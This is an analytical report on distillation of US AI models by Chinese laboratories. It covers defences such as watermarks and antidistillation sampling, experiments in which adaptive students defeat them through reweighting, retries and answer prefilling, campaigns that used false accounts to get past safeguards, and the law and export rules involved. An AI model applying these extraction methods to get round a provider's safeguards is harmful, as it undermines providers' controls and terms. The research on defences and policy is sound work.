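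The obvious weakness of a watermark is that rewriting the text can remove it. Javaheri and colleagues note that methods based on subtle patterns in text often fail once someone rephrases it. A laboratory that cleans up its training data with its own model might remove a watermark without knowing it was there. If it used the teacher for the cleaning, as Anthropic says Zhipu did, it would put the watermark back. Code and mathematics, the subjects collectors want most, also leave less room for a pattern because often only one next token makes sense.

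### Simple changes to the answers

Other defences try to make the text less useful as training data. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine versions of such defences in one experiment. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and the student was the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts about mathematics, programming and general tasks.

Jiang scored each defence on its effect on the student and its cost to customers. For a benchmark score $S$, these are

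$$\text{DE} = \frac{S(\text{student, defended})}{S(\text{student, undefended})} \qquad \text{DC} = 1 - \frac{S(\text{teacher, defended})}{S(\text{teacher, undefended})}$$

A good defence would have a DC near zero and a low DE, since the student would keep little of its ability. The table shows six of the nine versions. The mathematics test is MATH-500, the programming test is HumanEval+, and an AI judge scores conversation out of 10. The last column is the average DC over the three tests.

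| Defence | Student: mathematics | Student: programming | Student: conversation | Average cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |
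| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Worked steps removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Removing the worked steps was the only change that lowered the student's score much, and only in mathematics. In programming the score rose, though by only four correct answers on 164 problems. Jiang suggests that a student can learn from code without a separate explanation because the program itself contains the logic of the solution.

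Deliberate errors barely affected the student's performance in mathematics, even at a rate of 30%. This fits the s1 experiment, in which a student improved greatly after training on a dataset where a grading model judged almost half the solutions wrong. A collector could also discard many errors by running the code or checking the answers.

Two features of the experiment make its numbers hard to interpret. Jiang doesn't give the student's scores before training, so a ratio near 1 could mean that a defence failed or that the student had little to learn from this teacher. Removing the worked steps also cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Hiding text that a model has already written shouldn't make its final answer wrong, so the procedure probably lost or garbled many of the answers. If so, the student's poor result comes partly from damaged data, and customers would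 lose much less accuracy if a provider hid the reasoning properly.

The same paper's conclusion about paraphrasing is easier to accept, because a paraphrase that keeps an answer's meaning and correctness also keeps most of what a student model needs from it.

### Antidistillation sampling

A subtler method alters the teacher's choice of words as it writes. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) aims to produce text that remains likely under the teacher's own distribution but worsens a student trained on it. A provider doesn't know which student a collector will train, so the method uses a *proxy*, a small model that stands in for the student.

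Let $\theta_T$ be the teacher's weights, $\theta_P$ the proxy's weights and $\ell$ the proxy's loss on some task, such as a set of mathematics problems. For each possible next token $x_{t+1}$, the method asks how much that loss would change if the proxy took one small training step, of size $\eta$, on the token:

$$\Delta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta \nabla_{\theta_P} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

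A positive $\Delta$ means that the token would do the proxy harm. The teacher then draws its next token from

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_T) + \lambda\, \Delta(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term favours tokens the teacher would have used anyway, and the second favours harmful ones. A larger $\lambda$ gives the harm more weight.

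Computing $\Delta$ exactly would take a trial training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary, at every position. Savani and colleagues replaced this with a cheap approximation. They made a second copy of the proxy and moved its weights slightly in the direction that increases its loss:

$$\hat{\Delta}(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P + \epsilon \nabla \ell(\theta_P)) - \log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

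Here $\epsilon$ is a small number. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would push a student in the same bad direction. The provider has to run only the two copies of the proxy for each token it generates.

For example, suppose that at a temperature of 1 the teacher assigns a probability of 60% to "so", just under 40% to "then", and 0.01% to a word that makes no sense in the sentence. If the penalty term $\lambda\Delta$ is 0, 0.5 and 2 for the three words, their probabilities become about 48%, 52% and 0.06%. Swapping "so" and "then" is harmless to a reader. But if every position in a 1,000-token trace had the same odds, the chance of at least one nonsense word would rise from about 10% to 44%.

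The first results for antidistillation sampling looked good. The teacher could still score 70% while training on its traces left the student worse than no training. Raising the temperature enough to get the same effect cut the teacher's score to 20%. The teacher was DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, so the method worked on a student from a different model family than the proxy.

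### Students that fight back

In those experiments, the student trained once on everything it received. In three papers from 2026, the student could do more, and the defence was much weaker in each.

Allouah and colleagues gave more weight to the examples that seemed most useful for the student's task. They made no extra queries and did not rewrite the text. They also tested a defence of their own, *Product-of-Experts*, which draws each token from a mixture of the teacher and a weaker proxy:

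$$\pi_{\text{released}} \propto \pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\gamma}\; \pi_{\text{proxy}}^{\,\gamma}$$

A larger $\gamma$ moves the text towards what the proxy would have written. The table gives scores on GSM8K and the time needed to generate the text.

| Defence | Teacher's score | Ordinary student | Student that reweights | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
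| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

Reweighting undid most of the damage from antidistillation sampling. Customers' answers scored five points lower and took almost three times as long to generate, while the adaptive student's score fell by about five points. The method also made the text worse, and one trace in the paper consists mostly of the word "raiding" repeated. An AI judge found the reasoning easier to check with the proxy mixture.

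The method is also sensitive to which proxy is used. When the team replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a model half its size without changing $\lambda$, the teacher's score on GSM8K fell sharply to 21%, but using a smaller $\lambda$ restored it.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies the collector. They propose three things to state:

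- The query budget, $Q$, is the number of requests the collector can make.
- The data budget, $D$, is the number of different prompts it has.
- The interface profile, $P$, is what the API lets it send and what comes back, such as summaries, token probabilities or control over how an answer begins.

The original test of antidistillation sampling set $Q$ equal to $D$, so the student saw one answer per prompt. Libon and colleagues kept the same 5,231 prompts and the same models. Deleting repeated passages from the traces alone raised the student's score well above the published one. When the collector could make twice as many queries and ask again after a wrong answer, the student recovered almost fully at the three mildest of five settings. When the API also let the collector supply the first word of each answer, the student recovered almost fully at all five settings, given enough queries.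 Anthropic removed that feature from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

They also suggest choosing $Q$ so that the collector gets as many attempts as an honest customer would need, because customers will retry if a defence makes answers worse. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and attempts are independent, a customer needs $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$ queries per prompt on average. A stronger defence raises this number and therefore the collector's budget.

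Javaheri and colleagues followed distillation with reinforcement learning (RL). They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, using three strengths of antidistillation sampling that cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student nearly matched one trained on clean traces after RL. It also did better than a student trained with RL alone, so the altered traces still helped. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher useless. The team thinks even a 10% loss would probably be unacceptable to a provider.

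These experiments used small models and mostly school or competition mathematics, so the percentages won't carry over to Claude or GPT. The direction of the results is more reliable, because a well-funded laboratory can do everything that was done in these experiments and much more.

### What customers and students both want

All of these defences face the same difficulty, because customers pay for answers that are correct, clear and better than a weaker model could give, and those same qualities make the answers worth training on. Product-of-Experts shows this most directly. It suppresses text to which the teacher gives a much higher probability than the proxy does, and such text often reflects knowledge that the proxy lacks.

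A defence can also look better than it is if a test leaves out what customers need. One method, which rewrites reasoning traces, cut a student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6% and slightly improved the teacher's. But the method had mostly deleted the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues examined the published rewrites and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two.

Of these approaches, only withholding something the student needs can prevent learning, and only of the part withheld. Hiding the reasoning works if the summary and answer don't contain enough to reconstruct it. Refusing to answer withholds more, as when safeguards kept Zhipu from copying Fable 5's hacking skills. Paraphrasing and milder forms of antidistillation sampling mainly make the data more expensive, by requiring extra queries, filtering or RL. Watermarks don't prevent learning or make it more expensive,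 unless the risk of exposure deters a laboratory.

Providers can withhold little in agentic coding, which several of the accused companies wanted most. The customer has to receive a working program and usually also sees the commands the agent ran and the files it changed, all of which a collector can save.

### Worse answers for suspected collectors

A provider could spare most customers by altering answers only for accounts it suspects of distillation. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommends this. A collector may not notice altered answers for weeks, whereas a banned collector knows at once that it needs another account.

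The risk falls on customers the provider wrongly suspects, who can easily outnumber the collectors. If a provider put errors into 5% of its answers to flagged accounts, an innocent engineer whose coding agent makes 500 requests a day would get 25 bad answers a day, with no warning and no reason to appeal. In Jiang's experiment, errors at that rate lowered the student model's mathematics score by about one point.

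Providers have already altered what customers receive without telling them. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the API could add descriptions of non-existent tools to a session's instructions. The code also showed that Anthropic summarised the reasoning between an agent's steps.

The invisible safeguards on Fable 5, for which Anthropic later apologised, went further. In a passage Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said it would quietly make the model less effective for people using it to develop competing AI models. The methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguards did not target distillation attempts, which Anthropic said it would handle visibly. OODA Loop's *Anthropic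 apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails* reported that making the safeguards visible may lead Fable 5 to refuse more requests.

Hiding reasoning traces deprives outside researchers and users of useful information, even when a provider is open about doing it. Interconnects points out that prominent early research on reasoning models used Gemini's traces before Google hid them. O’Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents, because it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. A trace isn't a fully reliable record of why a model did something, but without it an outsider has only the summary and the model's actions to go on.

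Visible safeguards can distort research as well. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when a safeguard passed a prompt from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 during independent testing, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer. A tester who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answer.

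## Terms of service, the law and the US government's response

A company can ban accounts and hide its model's reasoning without anyone's permission, but it needs a court or a government to make a laboratory pay for answers already collected or stop using them. As of early December 2026, no US AI company appears to have sued a Chinese laboratory over distillation, and the US government does not appear to have penalised one for it.

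### What the terms of service can do

OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic and Google have similar rules for Claude and Gemini. If a customer breaks the rule, the company can close the account immediately, sue for damages, or ask a court to order the customer to stop.

A lawsuit works best against a customer who signed up under its own name, but the Chinese laboratories mostly went through resellers. A contract generally binds only the parties to it, so Anthropic would have to show that the reseller was acting for the laboratory, or that the laboratory knowingly induced the reseller to break the terms. SenseTime would be even harder to sue, because Anthropic says SenseTime bought finished transcripts from data vendors, which didn't require an account.

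Anthropic would then have to prove its loss. The main loss would be customers who later chose a Chinese model over Claude. If Kimi K3 took $100 million of sales from Anthropic, a court would want to know how many of those sales K3 would have won without training on Claude's answers, and nobody has measured that.

Collecting the money would also be difficult. Chinese courts seldom enforce US judgments, so collection would depend largely on whether the defendant has assets outside China. Alibaba has a large international business, but a laboratory that works mainly in China would have fewer assets abroad to seize. Companies can still sue Chinese AI developers in US courts. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in 2025, alleging that its video generator infringed their copyrights.

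A lawsuit could produce evidence missing from the public dispute, because a US court can order a defendant to hand over its training records. But Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. The defendant could also demand Anthropic's records, and Anthropic might have to explain how it traces accounts, which it would rather resellers didn't know.

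### Copyright, trade secrets and computer-access law

Copyright offers little protection for a model's answers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, so text that Claude writes on its own probably has none. OpenAI and Anthropic also give customers whatever rights the companies have in the output. Copyright protects wording rather than the method behind it, which is what a laboratory that distils a model mainly wants.

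One copyright case resembles distillation more than most. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against a start-up that used content from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing research tool. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in AI cases almost immediately. However, human editors wrote the Westlaw material, so the ruling gives little support to a company seeking to protect text that an AI model generated.

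Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An answer that any paying customer can read isn't secret. Hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, since Anthropic encrypts it and OpenAI tries to stop its models from revealing it. Hiding the reasoning may therefore also help a company in court. The full reasoning traces that customers could read in Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be much harder to claim as secrets.

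The owner must also show that the other side used improper means. The federal statute treats misrepresentation as improper but allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. A laboratory that opened its account honestly could argue that it had only studied Claude's behaviour, but this defence would be weaker for a laboratory that used thousands of false accounts.

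*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) might help a model provider. The defendants used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could make the same argument against someone who collects millions of its model's answers, but it would have to persuade a court that a model's abilities are like the contents of a database.

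The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-access law, punishes access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer who trains a model on answers from a valid account breaks a contract but probably does not violate the Act. A provider has a better case against someone who uses a stolen API key or returns under a false name after a ban.

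### The Kratsios memo

On 23 April 2026, three months before accusing Moonshot of stealing from Fable 5, Michael Kratsios addressed a memo on distillation to the heads of US departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In it, he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He added that distillation lets them remove security protocols from the models they train, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

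Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a legal analysis, lists what the memo committed the administration to do:

- share information with US AI companies about the campaigns, including who is behind them and how they work
- help the companies coordinate with each other
- develop best practices for detecting and stopping distillation
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

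Only the last of these deals with penalties, and it doesn't commit the government to any specific action. The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The warnings don't seem to have deterred anyone, since Anthropic dated most of the roughly 190 million exchanges it reported to the months that followed.

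The second commitment addresses the risk that competitors will break antitrust law by exchanging information. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about this was limiting what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google told each other about distillation. Just Security's writer thinks courts would probably allow narrow exchanges, such as lists of fraudulent accounts, but that cautious company lawyers will slow them down anyway. The writer's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which said antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate information sharing.

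### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The most detailed proposal is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended and approved it by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's tracker page for the bill. Just Security noted that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. It apparently had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. The details below come from the version introduced in April.

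The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model, where the querying does at least one of three things:

1. It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
3. It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs to train another model.

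The first two cover deception, but the third covers training itself, so a laboratory that used its real name and paid every bill could still commit an attack by ignoring the terms. The provider's lawyers would then decide which conduct could lead to federal sanctions by rewording a private contract. Critics object that terms vary between companies and change often, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). These critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

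Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, coordination, subject or timing relative to another model's development. They would not have to prove how a developer in Beijing used the answers. But ordinary programming with Claude could fit the same description, because engineers are also busiest when they are finishing a model.

The State Department would have 180 days to assess who had carried out such attacks and who had supplied the accounts. It would publish a list of attackers, but would need the model owners' permission to publish their confidential information. Outsiders could therefore get a list of names without the supporting records, as they did from the agencies' September advisory. 何 reports a proposal to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

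According to Just Security, the assessment could also establish how much each laboratory depends on distillation, which the public record doesn't show. That could help the government fit the penalty to the conduct.

The president could then freeze the attackers' US property and forbid Americans to deal with them. The bill says the president "may" impose these sanctions, and Just Security argues that this discretion gives the government leverage, because it can offer to withhold them if a laboratory stops its attacks. The argument depends on the laboratory believing that the government would otherwise impose them.

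The bill also requires officials to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. The vote covers only attackers identified after the first assessment is complete, which could leave as little as a month to identify any. For example, if the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due by 30 June and the vote by 30 July. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 would not by themselves trigger a vote, although the Commerce Department can already list a company whose conduct threatens US national security.

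### What a listing would do

IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the White House should go beyond the Kratsios memo by addressing the link between distillation and access to advanced chips, and by adding specific accountability measures. A writer in Just Security has proposed starting with Entity List designations and moving to broader sanctions if the distillation campaigns continue. US exporters need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List.

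The US government had listed no company over distillation by mid-October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). On 24 November, it listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed, but for suspected diversion of AI chips to China (full list in ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*). Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will fight the decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

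Two of the seven companies in Anthropic's September report, SenseTime and Zhipu, were on the Entity List before the conduct it described, so they offer some evidence of how well a listing deters distillation. The US government had listed SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, for other reasons. Anthropic still attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Zhipu in the summer of 2026. Both companies had little to lose from being listed again, so they are a weak test of how Moonshot or DeepSeek would react to the threat. But they show that a company can keep distilling after the government lists it, and an export licence rule doesn't stop a reseller from opening an account in Singapore.

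Freezing assets and banning transactions would hurt more, but these measures would also harm US companies. Just Security warns that they could disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and raise hard questions for US firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), summarising a congressional investigation, reports that one of those firms, Airbnb, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Another, Anysphere, built Composer 2, the main in-house model of its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. If Moonshot's models did learn from Claude, some of what they learned now helps Cursor, an American product that competes with Claude Code. DoorDash told the investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system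 could take up to six months.

### Two more proposals from Congress

In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-model developers rely on. The bill creates no penalties, so a poor definition would do less damage here than in a sanctions law, but other laws could later adopt the same definition.

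Harrigan told Johnson that China could stay six to 12 months behind the United States for "5 to 10% of the spend" by distilling, and then overtake it when the American market falters. Harrigan gave no source for the percentage, and a laboratory that pretrains its own base model would struggle to keep its spending that low.

The investigation of Airbnb and the others ended on 20 November with a report from the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, announced in the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). In the report's third finding, the committees concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. According to Bot Mutiny, they cited the September advisory as support, but the advisory did not test that claim.

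The second half of that finding, that American firms also help supply the data that trains Chinese models, has received less attention. Bot Mutiny writes that the committees cited, but did not confirm, a Forbes report that US data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. If Forbes is right, those annual sales are roughly nine to 22 times the estimated cost of all the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The price of data is a poor guide to its usefulness, but a policy aimed only at false accounts would not restrict this trade.

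The chairmen made 12 recommendations, with one part under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". Others would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, create a standard for tracing a model's origins, and pay for an American open-weight alternative. Banning Chinese models from federal systems would reduce the income from any that were distilled, but it would apply equally to those trained without American outputs.

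### Deception or technique

The Kratsios memo mainly targeted deception, since it described campaigns that used proxy accounts and tricks to get past safeguards. The terms of service and H.R. 8283 cover both deception and the technique itself. What the AI Cyber Defense Act targets depends on the definition NIST writes. The table compares H.R. 8283, as introduced, with the critics' narrower rule, which requires both account fraud and systematic extraction.

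| Case | H.R. 8283 | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory collects training data through thousands of false accounts | Covered | Covered |
| A Chinese laboratory buys saved transcripts from a data vendor | Unclear, because the laboratory sent no queries | Not covered |
| A South Korean university trains a model on answers from its own paid account, against the terms | Covered | Not covered |
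| The Allen Institute for AI uses GPT-4.1 to improve Olmo's training data | No sanctions, because the institute is American | Not covered |
| Moonshot trains on gpt-oss-20b, which has open weights | Not covered | Not covered |

The South Korean university falls under H.R. 8283 because the bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, wherever they are based. The government would be unlikely to sanction a university for this, but a researcher there might avoid US models rather than trust officials not to sanction it.

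The narrower rule against fraud also requires less guesswork than a rule against training, because a provider's own records can reveal fraud but seldom show what a laboratory trained on. Its main gap is the sale of transcripts. Congress could close that gap by penalising anyone who knowingly buys data that someone else collected through fraud.

### The objection that US companies did the same

AI companies trained their own models on books, articles, pictures and songs without asking the people who made them. Johnson (2026) noted in July, in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, that this makes who owns the data in AI systems a fraught question. The lawsuits continue, and Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* reports that the owners of copyrights in 274 songs recorded by Presley have sued Anthropic for nearly $50 million.

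AI companies usually answer such suits by arguing, with some success, that training on text is fair use, which needs no permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge ruled that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

This defence makes it awkward to call distillation theft. If Anthropic may train on a novel it bought, it is hard to see why another laboratory would be stealing by training on answers it bought, particularly as the answers have no human author. Anthropic can point out that its customers, unlike readers of novels, accept a contract, but breaking a contract is not theft.

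The objection is much weaker as a defence of using false accounts. An author's complaint against Anthropic doesn't entitle DeepSeek to use someone else's identity or a stolen API key. Anthropic can consistently consider it fair to train on lawfully obtained text and unfair to obtain text by lying. The *Bartz* ruling similarly treated bought books differently from pirated ones.

### The objection from open research

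Nathan Lambert makes a more practical objection in his essay *The distillation panic*. He argues that distillation is an ordinary research method and that a broad ban would hurt the Americans who build open models. Olmo 3, for example, relied on other companies' models at almost every stage after pretraining.

As written, H.R. 8283 mostly avoids this problem, because it exempts training that the model's owner permits and its sanctions apply only to foreigners. The indirect effects are harder to avoid. A developer who wants to release a good open model may turn to Chinese teacher models, whose licences are often looser. That would work against the chairmen's goal of reducing American dependence on Chinese models.

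### Beijing's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce has issued a denial, and Chinese academics have criticized the US measures. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the Kratsios memo as the start of a new round of technology controls in the name of distillation, and attributes them to American unease about China's open models. That reading is understandable, since the accusations grew as those models became more popular. But the false accounts would break the companies' rules even if Washington's motives were purely commercial.

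China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported in July that Beijing had also warned the United States against imposing sanctions. China could retaliate under a 2021 law that lets its government punish companies that help carry out foreign sanctions against the country. A cloud provider that cut off Alibaba on Washington's orders could therefore face penalties in its Chinese business. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, Airbnb and Anysphere could keep running the weights they have already downloaded but might not get the next version.

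## Chip controls when rivals can query the best models

While Congress debated penalties for distillation, the Commerce Department tightened the older policy of withholding chips by restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in other countries' data centres. It did so in November 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI were making their models harder to copy. Two Reuters reports from that month describe how much Chinese developers rely on chips abroad and on copying US models.

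### Distillation in Chinese papers and patents

Reuters published the first report on 17 November. Its journalists had reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carried the story, they found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Three of the papers describe training on OpenAI's models:

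- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.
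- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company, had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model.

These papers are better evidence than Anthropic's counts in one respect, because the researchers report that they trained on the outputs, while the counts show only what a laboratory collected. But the projects were small, and GPT-4o was almost two years old by the time of the third. The papers don't show how much any leading Chinese model gained from American ones.

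A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because a Chinese team can get an American model's answer to a hard question once and train on it as often as it likes. Reuters concluded that this could undercut the chip curbs, although distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

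People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave figures. The government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

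### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

According to the second report, a Reuters story published on 26 November, Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new chip restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

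The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is unlikely to explain why a model due that month wasn't ready. If the source is right, the safeguards slowed down at least one laboratory, which the comparisons of Kimi K3 with US models do not show. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, who called the safeguards a partial cause. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November. An increase of that size could easily have caused delays even without Anthropic's safeguards.

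Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 came out in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and K4 might slip to the middle of 2027. The Taiwanese site Yam News, summarising the Reuters report, says Moonshot trains on rented chips and prefers foreign suppliers. People familiar with the matter don't think computing power inside China can make up for the loss. Moonshot has rented more chips in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese ones.

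The forecast gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot depends on foreign data centres. If computing power limits all six months of its cycle, a doubling to twelve months means that it would lose half of its chips. If two of the six months go to planning and testing, which take as long with few chips as with many, the four months of computing would stretch to ten, and Moonshot would lose 60% of its chips. It could shorten the delay by training a smaller model, but that would also be a setback.

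Yam News adds that Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use. So the safeguards have stopped some distillation and shifted some to other companies' models. Moonshot told Chinese media in July that K3's performance came from its own changes to the architecture, not from distillation.

All of these accounts come from unnamed insiders, who may have reasons to exaggerate. A company might want Washington to soften the rule, or prefer to blame outside forces for a late product.

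### The chip rule of November 2026

Export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Indonesia. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said in its announcement that the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through remote computing in third countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

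Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how the rule works. A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. (The rule treats Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way.) Significant means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the limit comes to

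$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 760\ \text{H100s}$$

or about 750, the figure that Yam News gives. The table shows what a laboratory could do with 750 H100s, if each ran at the speed DeepSeek reached when it trained V3.

| Task | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a model like K3 on 30 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 years |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
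| SFT of a model like K3 on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²² | 14 hours |

The limit therefore makes it impractical to pretrain a frontier model in one foreign data centre, but it hardly affects supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the step that uses most distilled data. Only the model providers can do much to restrict that step.

Data centres count as one if their operator has networked them to share work. A laboratory could still rent 700 chips in each of several separate centres, which would be useful for experiments but not for one large pretraining run. Centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with a US parent.

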